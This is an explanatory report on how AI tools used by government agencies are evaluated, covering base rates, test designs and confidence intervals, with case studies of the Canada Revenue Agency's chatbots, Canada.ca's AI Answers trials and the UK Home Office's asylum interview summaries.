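# How well AI tools work in government agencies: evidence from audits, pilots and shadow tests

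## How an AI tool is tested on an agency's real work

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to answer questions from the public, summarise case files, take notes in medical appointments, flag welfare applications for investigation and match faces to photographs. Many of the newer tools run on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Others are statistical models that give each case a score or a yes/no flag. Evaluators check a tool's output against real or realistic work to learn how often it fails and whether the agency does better with it than without it.

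The first accuracy figure an official sees usually comes from the supplier. Even if the supplier measured it correctly, a figure such as 95% can be a poor predictor of what will happen when the official's own office uses the tool. The office's cases may differ from the supplier's test cases, the feature the tool looks for may be rarer there, and staff will react to what the tool shows them.

### Why a supplier's figure may not carry over

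Many such figures come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of its publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, warns that the two can differ. Generalized accuracy is also more uncertain, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the wider set. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark therefore may not show that they differ on the wider set.

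Even when a tool's accuracy on a benchmark generalizes to other questions, it does so only for similar ones, and an agency's questions may be different. In *Project Kaleidoscope*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation software they built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, because public benchmarks rarely matched the users, context or policies of the teams they worked with. For example, an AI assistant for staff has to apply their employer's leave rules, which no public benchmark contains.

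*OWE-Bench* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases matters. It is a set of long engineering tasks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. The three strongest models scored on both visible and hidden cases reached 64 on the cases they could see while working and 48 on the hidden ones. In five of the nine tasks where the visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points, and it grew where the hidden cases tested something the visible ones did not. Engineering is not casework, so the 16-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the gap in a benefits office. The pattern is still a reason to ask a supplier where the test cases came from and whether the model had seen them before, because test questions that leak into training data inflate the score. NIST withholds the test data in the evaluation programme it announced in July 2026 for this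 reason, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) covers 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, in which systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how common the problem is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

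### The four outcomes of a flag

For tools that answer yes or no, the largest surprise often comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that really have the feature the tool looks for. Take an office with 10,000 applications, of which 7% need investigation. A tool catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Every application ends in one of four cells:

| | Needs investigation | Does not need it | Total |
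|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 right flags | 1,860 wrong flags | 2,420 |
| Not flagged | 140 missed | 7,440 rightly left alone | 7,580 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call the four outcomes true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The 1,860 wrong flags, or false positives, are 20% of the 9,300 applications that did not need investigation (the false positive rate) and 77% of the 2,420 flags (the false discovery rate). So a supplier can correctly quote 20% for the same tool that an investigator complains is wrong in about three flags out of four.

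With b for the base rate, s for the share of real cases caught and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]

The share of flags that are wrong depends mostly on the base rate, which is the share of applications that need investigation. If the supplier had tested the same tool on a set in which half the applications needed investigation, 20% of its flags would have been wrong. In an office where only 1% need investigation, 96% would be wrong. A better tool might catch 95% of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flag only 5% of the others. At a base rate of 7%, it would still produce 465 wrong flags and 665 right ones for every 10,000 applications, so 41% of its flags would be wrong.

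Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The tool in the table is right about 8,000 applications out of 10,000, or 80%. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about 93% of them but would miss every case it was meant to find. An official who hears "95% accurate" therefore needs to ask for all four cells and the base rate in the supplier's test set.

Whether it is acceptable for 77% of flags to be wrong depends on what happens after an application is flagged. Officers who picked applications at random would find a problem in 7 of every 100 they opened, compared with 23 of every 100 if they followed the flags. The flags therefore help investigators, but they also put 1,860 applicants through a check they did not need. That may be trivial if the check is a second look at a form, and serious if the agency stops the payment meanwhile.

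The arithmetic doesn't cover what officers do after reading a flag. They may weed out the wrong flags, accept them through automation bias (the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement), or come to ignore the tool altogether. Testing the tool alone cannot show which of these happens.

### Six test designs

Evaluators can test an AI tool in several ways, which differ mainly in where the cases come from and what happens to the tool's output.

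| Design | Cases | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scoring of a random sample (a sampled evaluation) | Drawn at random from the tool's work | Experts mark it against a trusted answer |
| Test calls | Questions that auditors put to a public service while posing as ordinary callers or users | The auditors mark it against the correct answer |
| Procurement test | The same prepared inputs for every competing product | The buyer scores it and compares products |
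| Shadow run | Real cases | Evaluators compare it with the existing process; it affects nobody |
| Live pilot with a comparison group | Real cases, for a limited time | Staff use it in one group and work without it in the other |
| Review of logged outcomes | Real cases already handled | Reviewers count corrections, complaints and successful appeals |

Having an expert score a tool's answers is the most direct way to estimate its error rate. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an assistant that answers staff questions from human resources policies at Westminster City Council in London. A subject expert compiled 121 questions and approved 107 of the answers, or 88.4%, above the 80% pass mark the council's team had set beforehand. Approval ranged from 100% on six topics to 71% on professional development, a difference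 that can't be seen from the overall figure. Because the expert chose the questions, the result may not hold for the questions staff actually ask. A random sample of real questions would fix this, but it would not show whether staff notice wrong answers.

Test calls cover everything a caller would experience, including the menu, the wait and calls that never connect. The auditors write the questions, so they know the right answers in advance. They tend to ask general questions, because an auditor posing as a taxpayer has no tax file to ask about. The share of wrong answers therefore applies only to the auditors' mix of questions, and estimating the rate for all callers requires further evidence about what callers ask.

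A procurement test has the narrower purpose of comparing bidders. Giving every product the same recording or document lets the buyer rank them fairly, because differences in the input cannot explain differences in the scores. But prepared inputs are usually cleaner than real ones, and a supplier who has seen them can tune its product to fit. The version that staff use a year later may also differ from the one tested.

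In a shadow run, the tool processes real cases but staff do not act on its output, so nobody can be harmed by it. This makes a shadow run the natural step before the tool is used in decisions. Evaluators can compare the tool's output with the decisions officers made, but where the two disagree, somebody still has to find out which was right. If the tool flags 400 applications that no officer investigated, the agency won't know their true status until it investigates at least some of them. A shadow run also cannot show how staff would respond to the tool's output.

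Only a live pilot measures the tool and the staff together. The pilot needs a comparison group, because without one evaluators cannot separate the tool's effect from that of a quiet month or a new manager. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (updated in 2025) advises evaluators to consider random assignment first. An agency can randomise which officers get the tool, when they get it, or which applications they see it on. Randomising by application needs fewer officers, but each officer then switches between working with and without the tool, which may change how they decide. The guidance also asks evaluators to be open about whether a pilot's findings will hold at a larger scale and over time, because both the tool and its users change.

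Logged outcomes take little work to review and cover every case since release, so they can reveal errors too rare to show up in a sample. But they miss errors that nobody noticed or reported. The same guidance illustrates this problem with an invented example in which a department randomly gives some grant officers a tool that flags possible fraud. Each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the tool reject 10% of them, and officers without it reject 5%. The department cannot directly observe which rejections were wrong, so it uses successful appeals as an indirect measure. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

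That reading is too generous, because the overturn rate doesn't reflect how many applications each group rejected. The officers with the tool rejected 2,000 applications and the others rejected 1,000. If appeals overturned 4% of rejections in each group, 80 applicants with a good claim would have been wrongly rejected in the first group and 40 in the second. These counts leave out applicants who never appealed.

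### What counts as an error

Every design needs a reference standard, the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score the output. This is usually somebody's judgement. For example, a housing office might score a letter-sorting tool against the decisions of one senior officer who habitually marks letters about damp as routine. The tool would then score better by copying that habit than by marking those letters as urgent.

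A second expert helps to reveal such habits, and sometimes shows that a question has no single right answer. If two officers sort the same 100 letters and agree on 85, a tool that matches either of them on 84 may be as good as this test can detect. How much experts agree depends on what they are judging. At Westminster, Knights and colleagues had two people grade the same 118 conversations from a website assistant and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The graders reached 0.97 or more on whether answers were relevant or toxic, but only about 0.65 on whether they were concise and whether they contained risky content. The lower agreement on risky content is a concern because it is a safety question.

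Since expert time is scarce, some teams use a second language model for grading after comparing its marks with human ones. The Westminster team found no detectable difference between the model's marks and the human marks on six of seven criteria, but the model was far harsher on conciseness. Tan and colleagues count a model's grades towards the overall score only if the grades agree well enough with human labels on a subset. They treat that threshold as a local quality check, not a guarantee of correctness. Their software also shows reviewers a suggested label but makes them choose one from the full list, so that they cannot simply click "approve". A reference standard may be biased towards the machine's answer if experts see that answer while producing the standard.

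Evaluators draw their sample from a set of cases called the sampling frame, and the results apply only to that set. If a licensing office samples only calls that ended in a completed form, its transcription tool may look excellent because the sample excludes callers who gave up when the tool misheard them. Singapore's developers at first had their test generator produce equal numbers of typical and unusual questions, but pilot users found that unusual questions were much less common in practice. Such a test can overstate the error rate in everyday use, even if it is useful for finding weak spots.

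A tool's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per fact or per letter. If a tool drafts 100 letters with 20 facts each and gets 40 facts wrong, its error rate per fact is 2%. If those errors fall in 30 different letters, 30% of the letters contain at least one error, and this is the figure that matters to an applicant who receives a letter. Errors also tend to cluster within letters, so checking 2,000 facts from 100 letters provides less evidence than 2,000 independent checks would.

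These numbers mean little without a human baseline, which is how well staff do the same task without the tool, scored in the same way. If a tool misfiles 6% of forms, for example, it does better than clerks who misfile 9%. Evaluators have to measure the baseline before the tool is introduced, because afterwards few people still do the work the old way. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), written by evaluators at the UK Department for Business and Trade, lists comparison with the existing way of delivering a service among its questions for any deployed tool. To check claims of saved time, the evaluators planned to observe colleagues doing the same task with and without an AI assistant.

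### How many cases are enough

A sample gives an estimate, and a second sample would give a slightly different one. The confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with the sample, here at the 95% level. With p for the rate observed in the sample and n for the number of cases, the textbook formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If experts find 20 faulty summaries among 400, the observed error rate is 5% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 7.1%, which is narrow enough for most decisions. If only 20 of those 400 summaries came from cases in a minority language and one of them was faulty, the rate for that group is also 5%, but the same formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative error rates.

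NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, treats an impossible limit of this kind as the mark of an inferior method and gives Wilson's formula instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

One fault in 20 minority-language summaries gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 23.6% for the fault rate. The sample is too small to show whether the tool is nearly faultless in that language or wrong in almost a quarter of cases. Westminster's 107 approvals out of 121 give an interval of 82% to 93%, which lies above the 80% pass mark.

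The textbook formula also fails in larger samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that when the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or the closely related Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they prefer Agresti and Coull's simpler method, which at the 95% level adds two successes and two failures to the counts before applying the ordinary formula.

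A separate rule applies when a test finds no errors. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by the surgeon Eypasch (1995), credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley and recommends it for samples above 30. Eypasch had in mind surgeons who reported operations without complications, but the rule applies equally to an office that checks 150 AI summaries and finds nothing wrong. The true failure rate could still be 2%, which would mean 800 faulty summaries a year in an office that produces 40,000. When Westminster's expert approved all ten answers from a second assistant, the team ran no statistical test because the sample was so small. Solving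 the equation exactly for ten cases shows that the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

Rare errors therefore demand large samples. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should shrink along with the rate being measured. A margin of four percentage points is reasonable around 10% and meaningless around 0.1%. With the margin set at a fraction m of the expected rate p, the textbook formula turns into a sample size:

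n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (m²p)

| True error rate | Cases needed, margin of half the rate | Cases needed, margin of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 380,000 |

When an error is ten times rarer, an evaluator has to check about ten times as many cases to measure its rate. An evaluator who checks 600 cases for an error that occurs once in 1,000 will find none more often than not, and the textbook formula will then give a confidence interval of 0% to 0%.

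For a yes/no tool the shortage is worse than the total suggests, because evaluators can measure how many cases the tool misses only from those that really have the feature. In the office with the 7% base rate, a random sample of 1,000 applications contains about 70 that need investigation. Evaluators can draw more of the scarce cases, or more from a small language group, and then weight the results back to their true proportions, as the UK guidance advises for small groups. Few agencies will pay experts to read 15,000 summaries to check for an error that happens once in 1,000, so most depend on staff and applicants to report such errors and on somebody to record them.

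## Canada's tax and Canada.ca chatbots: test questions and scored samples

The Canada Revenue Agency, which received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, has also answered tax questions through a chatbot on its website since 2020. It moved to a generative version in 2025. A separate federal team has tested AI Answers, a chatbot for all of Canada.ca, the government's website. Published accuracy scores for these three chatbots range from 33% to 96.7%, but the testers asked different questions and marked the answers by different rules.

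### Six questions for Charlie

The lowest score comes from an audit of the agency's call centres, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). The auditors asked Charlie, the agency's first chatbot, six tax questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other AI tools publicly available online answered five. The auditors did not publish the questions or name the other tools. They found Charlie's answers brief, with little context.

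Charlie got two out of six questions right, or 33%, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 10% to 70% for its true rate. A more cautious "exact" method gives 4% to 78%. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a tool would get two or more questions right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a tool would get two or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. For the other tools, which got five out of six, the exact interval is 36% to 99.6%, so it overlaps widely with Charlie's.

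All the tools were asked the same six questions, so it is fairer to compare them question by question. If the public tools also got right the two questions that Charlie got right, the whole gap consists of three questions. If two equally good tools differed on three questions, all three would favour the same tool one time in four. The result suggests that the public tools are better, but it is far from proof.

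A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would get two or fewer of the auditors' six questions right about once in 800 such tests, so Charlie was almost certainly less accurate than that on questions of this kind. The agency told Parliament in December 2025 that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had at one time been 70% (Nardi, 2025, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*). The auditors' test is too small to refute that figure, because a chatbot that was right 70% of the time would score two or lower in about 7% of such tests.

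Charlie's score also depended on which subjects the test covered. Charlie was rule-based and answered from scripts fixed in advance, according to Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*. Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that the scripts held only general information on personal income tax, so Charlie "had a hard time" with business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). A tool with that limit could score 2 out of 6 by answering only the two individual-tax questions correctly. The auditors did not publish which two answers were right, so it is unknown whether this happened. If most of Charlie's users asked about personal taxes, a test with one third business questions would understate how often it helped them, though those questions would still be relevant to business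 owners.

Accounts of the result soon left out the qualifications. A week after the report came out, Hogan told MPs that Charlie "got it right 33 per cent of the time", which she called a little more accurate than asking an agent about personal taxes. Castanet's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff* reported the remark, and the headline on Nardi's National Post article described the chatbot as "wrong most of the time". Hogan compared Charlie's score across three subjects with the human agents' score in their worst subject. If the three subjects count equally, the agents averaged 42%, better than Charlie's 33%. But Charlie was asked only six questions, so one more right answer would have raised its score to 50%.

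### 17% and 92% for the same agents

The auditors had much more evidence on the human agents. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 test calls, 17 of them on a line for the northern territories, and asked up to five general questions in each. They marked the answers separately for accuracy and completeness. They also drew a representative sample of 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each subject, and marked those the same way. The recordings included account-specific calls, in which an agent opens the caller's file, for example to check on a benefit application.

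Each cell below gives the share of accurate answers, then the share of complete ones.

| Subject | Test calls (general questions only) | Recordings, general questions | Recordings, account-specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17%, 17% | 50%, 38% | 93%, 86% |
| Benefits | 56%, 33% | 89%, 89% | 98%, 90% |
| Business taxes | 54%, 31% | 80%, 80% | 71%, 61% |

The Canada Revenue Agency's own figures are much higher. Its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season*, from February 2026, put accuracy at 92% for the fiscal year to date. For the year before, its briefing notes for the commissioner's hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), reported 94% based on more than 130,000 reviewed calls.

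Most of the gap between 17% and 92% comes from the kind of question. The test callers asked only general questions, which make up about 20% of the calls that agents answer. The other 80% are account-specific, and agents did far better on those for individual taxes and benefits. For business taxes, agents in the recordings did worse on account-specific questions, getting 71% right compared with 80% of general ones.

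The auditors published percentages without the counts behind them, but most of the counts can be worked out by assuming that each recording got one mark. For the 51 recordings on individual taxes, the published figures fit only a split of 8 general calls and 43 account-specific ones. For benefits, the split is 9 and 42. The 50% for general individual-tax questions is therefore 4 calls out of 8, with an interval of 22% to 78%. Across both kinds of question, agents got 44 of the 51 individual-tax calls right, or 86%. Across all three subjects, they got about 130 of the 153 calls right, or 85%, with an interval of 78% to 90%. Weighting the subjects by how many calls agents answered in each barely changes the 85%.

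The mix of questions can't explain the second gap, between the auditors' 85% and the agency's 94%, because both samples came from real calls. Differences in marking probably explain some of it. The agency's trained evaluators listen to complete recordings and score them against a standard checklist. The auditors listened to 51 of the scored calls and marked them again.

| Subject | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
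|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

These percentages are consistent with 31 evaluations on individual taxes and 10 on each of the other subjects. If so, the agency's evaluators passed 45 of 51 calls as accurate and complete, while the auditors found 43 accurate and only 34 complete. The evaluators were therefore roughly right about accuracy, and their main failure was overlooking missing information. One evaluator marked a call as accurate after checking a single answer, though the agent's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that when an evaluator did notice an error, nobody tried to correct what the caller had been told.

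Agents also had little incentive to give complete answers. Accuracy and completeness together counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while handling time and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. The agency reported that over 130,000 hours of quality evaluation in 2024–25 led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training.

### The objection about sample size

Ministers defended the agency mainly by comparing sample sizes. Wayne Long, the secretary of state for the agency, told MPs in December 2025 that he would take the agency's 100,000 reviews over 167 calls "any day" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2025). At a hearing in February 2026, the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, described the audit as "50 calls out of 32 million" and said that the agency's own checks of 100,000 calls showed a 90% success rate. He added that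 the Auditor General got the same figures when she used the agency's method (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2026).

The 32 million hardly matters here, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many cases are in it, not on how many it was drawn from, unless it includes a sizeable share of them. The 50 may be the number of calls on individual taxes alone, since the 167 covered three subjects. Even if the auditors had collected only 50 answers on individual taxes, a result of 17% would give an interval of 9% to 30%. Errors that cluster by agent would widen this somewhat, but the interval would still be far below 90%.

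A large sample also doesn't correct errors in marking. With 130,000 reviews, chance could move a result of 94% by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but if the evaluators consistently overlook the same kinds of fault, the result will still be too high. The auditors found such a mistake using 51 second opinions.

Long argued, more convincingly, that 80% of calls concern the caller's own tax file and that agents do well on those. Commissioner Bob Hamilton made the same point to MPs in October, though he called the 17% a concern (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). This is a fair objection to the sampling frame, since 17% is not the share of all callers who get a right answer. But Champagne's claim that the same method gives the same figures is only partly true. From the recordings, the auditors got a figure close to the agency's on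 account-specific calls about individual taxes and benefits, but at least 20 points lower on business calls.

Both men said that they accepted the audit, although CJME reported that Long did not accept the findings from the 167 calls. The agency agreed with the recommendations and promised to give accuracy and completeness more weight by September 2026. To save money, it had already cut its reviews from eight calls per agent per month to five. By the arithmetic above, that cut barely reduces precision. Better marking would help far more than restoring the lost reviews.

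The agency's chatbots cannot see anyone's account and answer only general questions, where the agents did worst. The fair human baseline is therefore the agents' scores on general questions rather than the 92%. Those scores were 17%, 56% and 54% in the test calls, and 50%, 89% and 80% in the small set of recordings. The recordings cover what people really ask, including easy requests such as a contact number for another part of the agency, while the test calls cover substantive tax questions. Chatbot users presumably ask some of both.

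### The generative successor

By the time the audit appeared, the agency was already replacing Charlie's scripts with a chatbot that uses a large language model to write answers from the agency's pages on Canada.ca. The Canada Revenue Agency says a trial version answered more than 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025. In November the agency expanded the chatbot's source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, which added more business topics. That change addresses the gap in Charlie's scripts that Hogan had described.

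Tests before release suggested that the generative version of the chatbot was right "approximately 90%" of the time, but the agency said the number of questions it had answered correctly for the public "cannot be precisely determined without conducting a comprehensive review of all interaction transcripts". The agency gave this information in a written reply to Eric Melillo, a Conservative MP who had asked what the chatbot had cost. The government tabled the reply in Parliament in December 2025, and Nardi quoted from it. The chatbot had cost just over $18 million since 2018–19, most of it for salaries, and had received over 18 million questions.

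Nardi's quotations from the reply do not include the number of test questions, who wrote them or how the agency marked the answers. If there were 100 questions, a score of 90% would have a confidence interval of 83% to 94%. Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time* describes internal records in which 90% is the benchmark that managers set for the chatbot. If the team adjusted the chatbot until it passed, the 90% probably overstates its score on new questions. The article's headline wrongly presents the benchmark as a measured error rate.

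The statement about transcripts is true only in its narrowest sense. To know the exact number of right answers, someone would have to read them all. To know the rate closely enough to manage the service, 1,000 would do. The agency would list every answer from a given period, remove the small talk (Charlie received almost 180,000 "chit chat" interactions in 2024), draw 1,000 of the rest at random and have tax specialists mark them. If 900 turned out to be right, the margin would be:

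1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019

The agency could then report 90%, give or take about 2 points. The margin would be widest, at about 3 points, if the true rate were near 50%. At ten minutes an answer, the specialists would need less than 170 hours, compared with the more than 130,000 hours the agency spent evaluating phone calls in a single year.

If a tenth of the sampled questions came from businesses, the estimate for them would be based on about 100 answers and have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the agency might want to draw extra business questions. The specialists would also need a rule for scoring vague questions and those that the chatbot rightly declines to answer. Given the call-centre audit, it would make sense for someone outside the quality programme to re-mark part of the sample.

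The agency did collect feedback from users, and it was poor. An internal report dated 29 October found that 36.4% of those who left feedback were satisfied, according to Western Standard. The chatbot had sent people to obsolete forms and wrongly told them they could still change their direct deposit details by phone. It struggled with everyday questions, such as whether a return had arrived or how to recover an access code.

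A chatbot can be 90% accurate and still have a satisfaction rate of 36%. Officials noted that many users expected the chatbot to solve their problem. Without access to accounts, it can't tell them whether a return has arrived. Annoyed users are also more likely to leave feedback than satisfied ones. But the errors about forms and direct deposit are the kind of factual mistakes that a pre-release test should catch, and the feedback does not show how common they were.

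The chatbot has stayed in service. Global News' *The CRA says it's using AI* (April 2026) reports that it runs around the clock and gives only general information. It is one of 19 AI systems at the agency. The help page, Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, advises users to ask about one topic at a time and warns them not to treat the answers as professional tax advice. Canada Revenue Agency's news release *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot took more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, but gives no accuracy figure. If 90% of the answers were right, about 66,000 would have been wrong, and if 80% were right, about 131,000 would have been wrong.

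### AI Answers and its three trials

Another federal team did estimate accuracy from a sample of live answers. The Canada.ca Experience Office, which works on the government's shared website, built AI Answers to respond to questions about any federal service, including taxes. When somebody asks a question, the system searches government sites, downloads the relevant pages and has a language model write a short answer with a link to the next step. Staff wrote extra instructions for ten institutions, including the revenue agency. Because the system rereads the pages for each question, edits to a page, including mistakes, affect its answers immediately.

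The office ran three live pilots, in which real visitors got real answers. Each was larger than the one before.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Web pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers scored | 800, or about 229 | 994 | 1,155, including 174 scored automatically |
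| Accurate | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | no figure |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The office gives two incompatible counts of the questions that experts scored in the first trial. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reported an expert evaluation of 800 questions, and the office's later summary repeats this figure. But the summary's account of trial 2 gives the share of scored questions as 35%, up "from 13% in Trial 1", and 13% of the first trial's 1,763 questions is 229. The summary also puts the share scored across all three trials at 30% of 7,851 questions, or about 2,355. Subtracting the 994 and 1,155 scored in the later trials leaves about 206 for the first, which is close to 229 and far from 800. The smaller count is therefore more likely, unless the 800 refers to something else, such as answers that the team scored outside the trial.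 The interval around 94% would be 92% to 95% with 800 scored answers and 90% to 96% with 229. The main result holds either way, but the doubt over how many answers the experts read makes it harder to rely on the details.

A more serious gap is how the team picked the answers to score. An interval assumes a random sample, and the office does not describe one. In the third trial, staff from four partner departments each scored at least a quarter of the questions about their own content. If they took every fourth question, the selection would be harmless, but picking the questions they found easiest to judge would make the tool look better, and picking the ones that looked wrong would make it look worse. In the second trial, if errors had been twice as common among the 1,872 answers that nobody scored as among the 994 that experts scored, overall accuracy would have been about 92% instead of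 95%.

Even a random sample would represent only people who chose to try the tool. In the third trial, 2% of visitors to the Contact page clicked on the invitation, compared with about 0.5% on pages about Employment Insurance and 0.03% to 0.04% on health pages. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the tool would answer health questions from the general public.

### What the experts counted as accurate

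The office reported 95% accuracy and 5% errors in AI Answers' second trial, so every answer without an error counted as accurate. It used a separate label, "golden", for answers that were fully correct and useful. In the first trial, 66% of answers were golden and another 28% were accurate but fell short in some way. In the second trial, those shares were 80.5% and 14.5%. The most common complaint about answers that were accurate but not golden was that they linked to a general topic page when the user needed a specific one. The office did not publish the golden share for the third trial or its definition of an error.

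How much the middle group matters depends on the person asking. Somebody who gets a correct sentence and a link to a page one click above the right one will probably manage. Somebody who gets a correct but partial answer about Employment Insurance may miss a condition and lose money. The Auditor General tested completeness separately when marking calls, and the revenue agency's evaluators had been too lenient in judging it. When comparing the two projects, the golden share should be set against the auditors' completeness figures and the 95% against their accuracy figures.

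The golden share is also better evidence than accuracy that the tool improved. Its rise from 66% to 80.5% is much larger than chance would produce, even if the first figure rests on only 229 answers. The rise in accuracy from 94% to 95% could easily be due to chance. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the next one, from 95% to 96.7%, about one time in twenty. The third trial also used different pages, questions and markers, so the questions may have been easier or the marking more lenient.

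User feedback moved in the opposite direction, falling from 88% positive to 77% and then 65%. The office describes the last figure as holding up despite more complex topics. Harder topics could explain the drop, but so could a change in audience, from visitors who found the tool on a sign-in page to visitors who found it on pages about benefits and pay. Users judge whether they got what they came for, while experts check the text for mistakes. The gap between the two ratings was much larger at the revenue agency.

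The scoring also exposed errors on the government's own pages. Staff at Employment and Social Development Canada found outdated instructions for submitting forms and missing information about employee Records of Employment. A chatbot that repeats an outdated page gives the user a wrong answer without hallucinating. That answer passes if the scorer compares it with the page but fails if the scorer compares it with the current rules. The office has not said which comparison its experts made. Departments that score answers about their own pages may know the rules well enough to notice when a page is wrong, but they may also miss the same errors as whoever wrote it.

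The trials also tested whether the tool was less accurate in some languages, a known risk. English and French answers scored within a point of each other in every trial for which the office published both scores (95% and 94% in the first, 96.9% and 96.1% in the third). Questions in 19 other languages made up 8.4% of the first trial, and accuracy was lower for these, though the office did not publish by how much. After changes to translation and search, experts scored 94 answers in 22 other languages in the second trial and found a spread of marks similar to that for English and French. This suggests that the approach works in general, but about four answers per language is far too few to judge its accuracy in any one of them.

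### The automatic scores

In the third trial, 174 of the 1,155 scores (15%) were automatic. The office describes these as evaluations "of similar answers to similar questions", which suggests that the system matched each new answer with one an expert had already marked. This saves time because many visitors ask nearly the same thing.

The automatic scores probably did not distort the result much. An accuracy of 96.7% implies about 38 errors among the 1,155 answers. If all of those errors were among the 981 answers that people scored, and the 174 scored automatically all passed, accuracy among the human-scored answers would still be 96.1%. Ten errors missed by the automatic scoring would lower the overall figure by 0.9 points, so it would be badly wrong only if many were missed.

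They also add less evidence than their number suggests, because a mark carried over from an earlier answer repeats any mistake the expert made. Two answers that look alike may also differ in one date or dollar amount, which is where a tax or benefits answer usually goes wrong. The office says automatic scoring got better during the trial but doesn't report how often it agreed with the experts. It could have run the agreement check that Tan and colleagues use in Singapore with little extra work, by having experts score the 174 answers without seeing the machine's marks.

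### The decision to widen the trials

After the third trial, the office wrote that it was working "towards a wider roll-out in 2026". It did not name a date or an accuracy level that AI Answers had to reach first, whereas Westminster's team had set an 80% pass mark. The third trial was a beta test, which visitors reached through banners on participating departments' pages.

The office reported no human baseline for any of the trials. The trials did not measure how often visitors without AI Answers get a right answer by searching the site themselves, phoning or going to an office. In the second trial, the office showed its invitation to visitors chosen at random on 12 pages. It could have compared them with the visitors who did not see the invitation, for instance by asking both groups whether they had found what they needed. Instead, it published users' own estimates. Of those in trial 2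 who said an answer had helped, 11% said it had saved them a call and 10% said it had saved them a visit.

After a wider roll-out, the experts will also be able to read a smaller share of the answers. In the second and third trials, they and the machine scored more than a third of all answers, which is feasible for 3,000 questions but not for the 657,000 the revenue agency received in ten weeks. A smaller share would be enough. A random sample of 1,000 answers a month would keep the margin of error around a 96.7% score to about one percentage point, provided the marking rules are published with the result.

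## The UK Home Office's asylum interview summaries

When the UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, piloted AI summaries of asylum interviews, specialists read every summary and removed the faulty ones before caseworkers saw them. By contrast, the experts who marked Canada's AI Answers read its replies after members of the public had received them. The Home Office's screening protected claimants, but it meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would notice a faulty summary. Since April 2026, caseworkers have used the tool without that screening.

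### Two pilots in 2024

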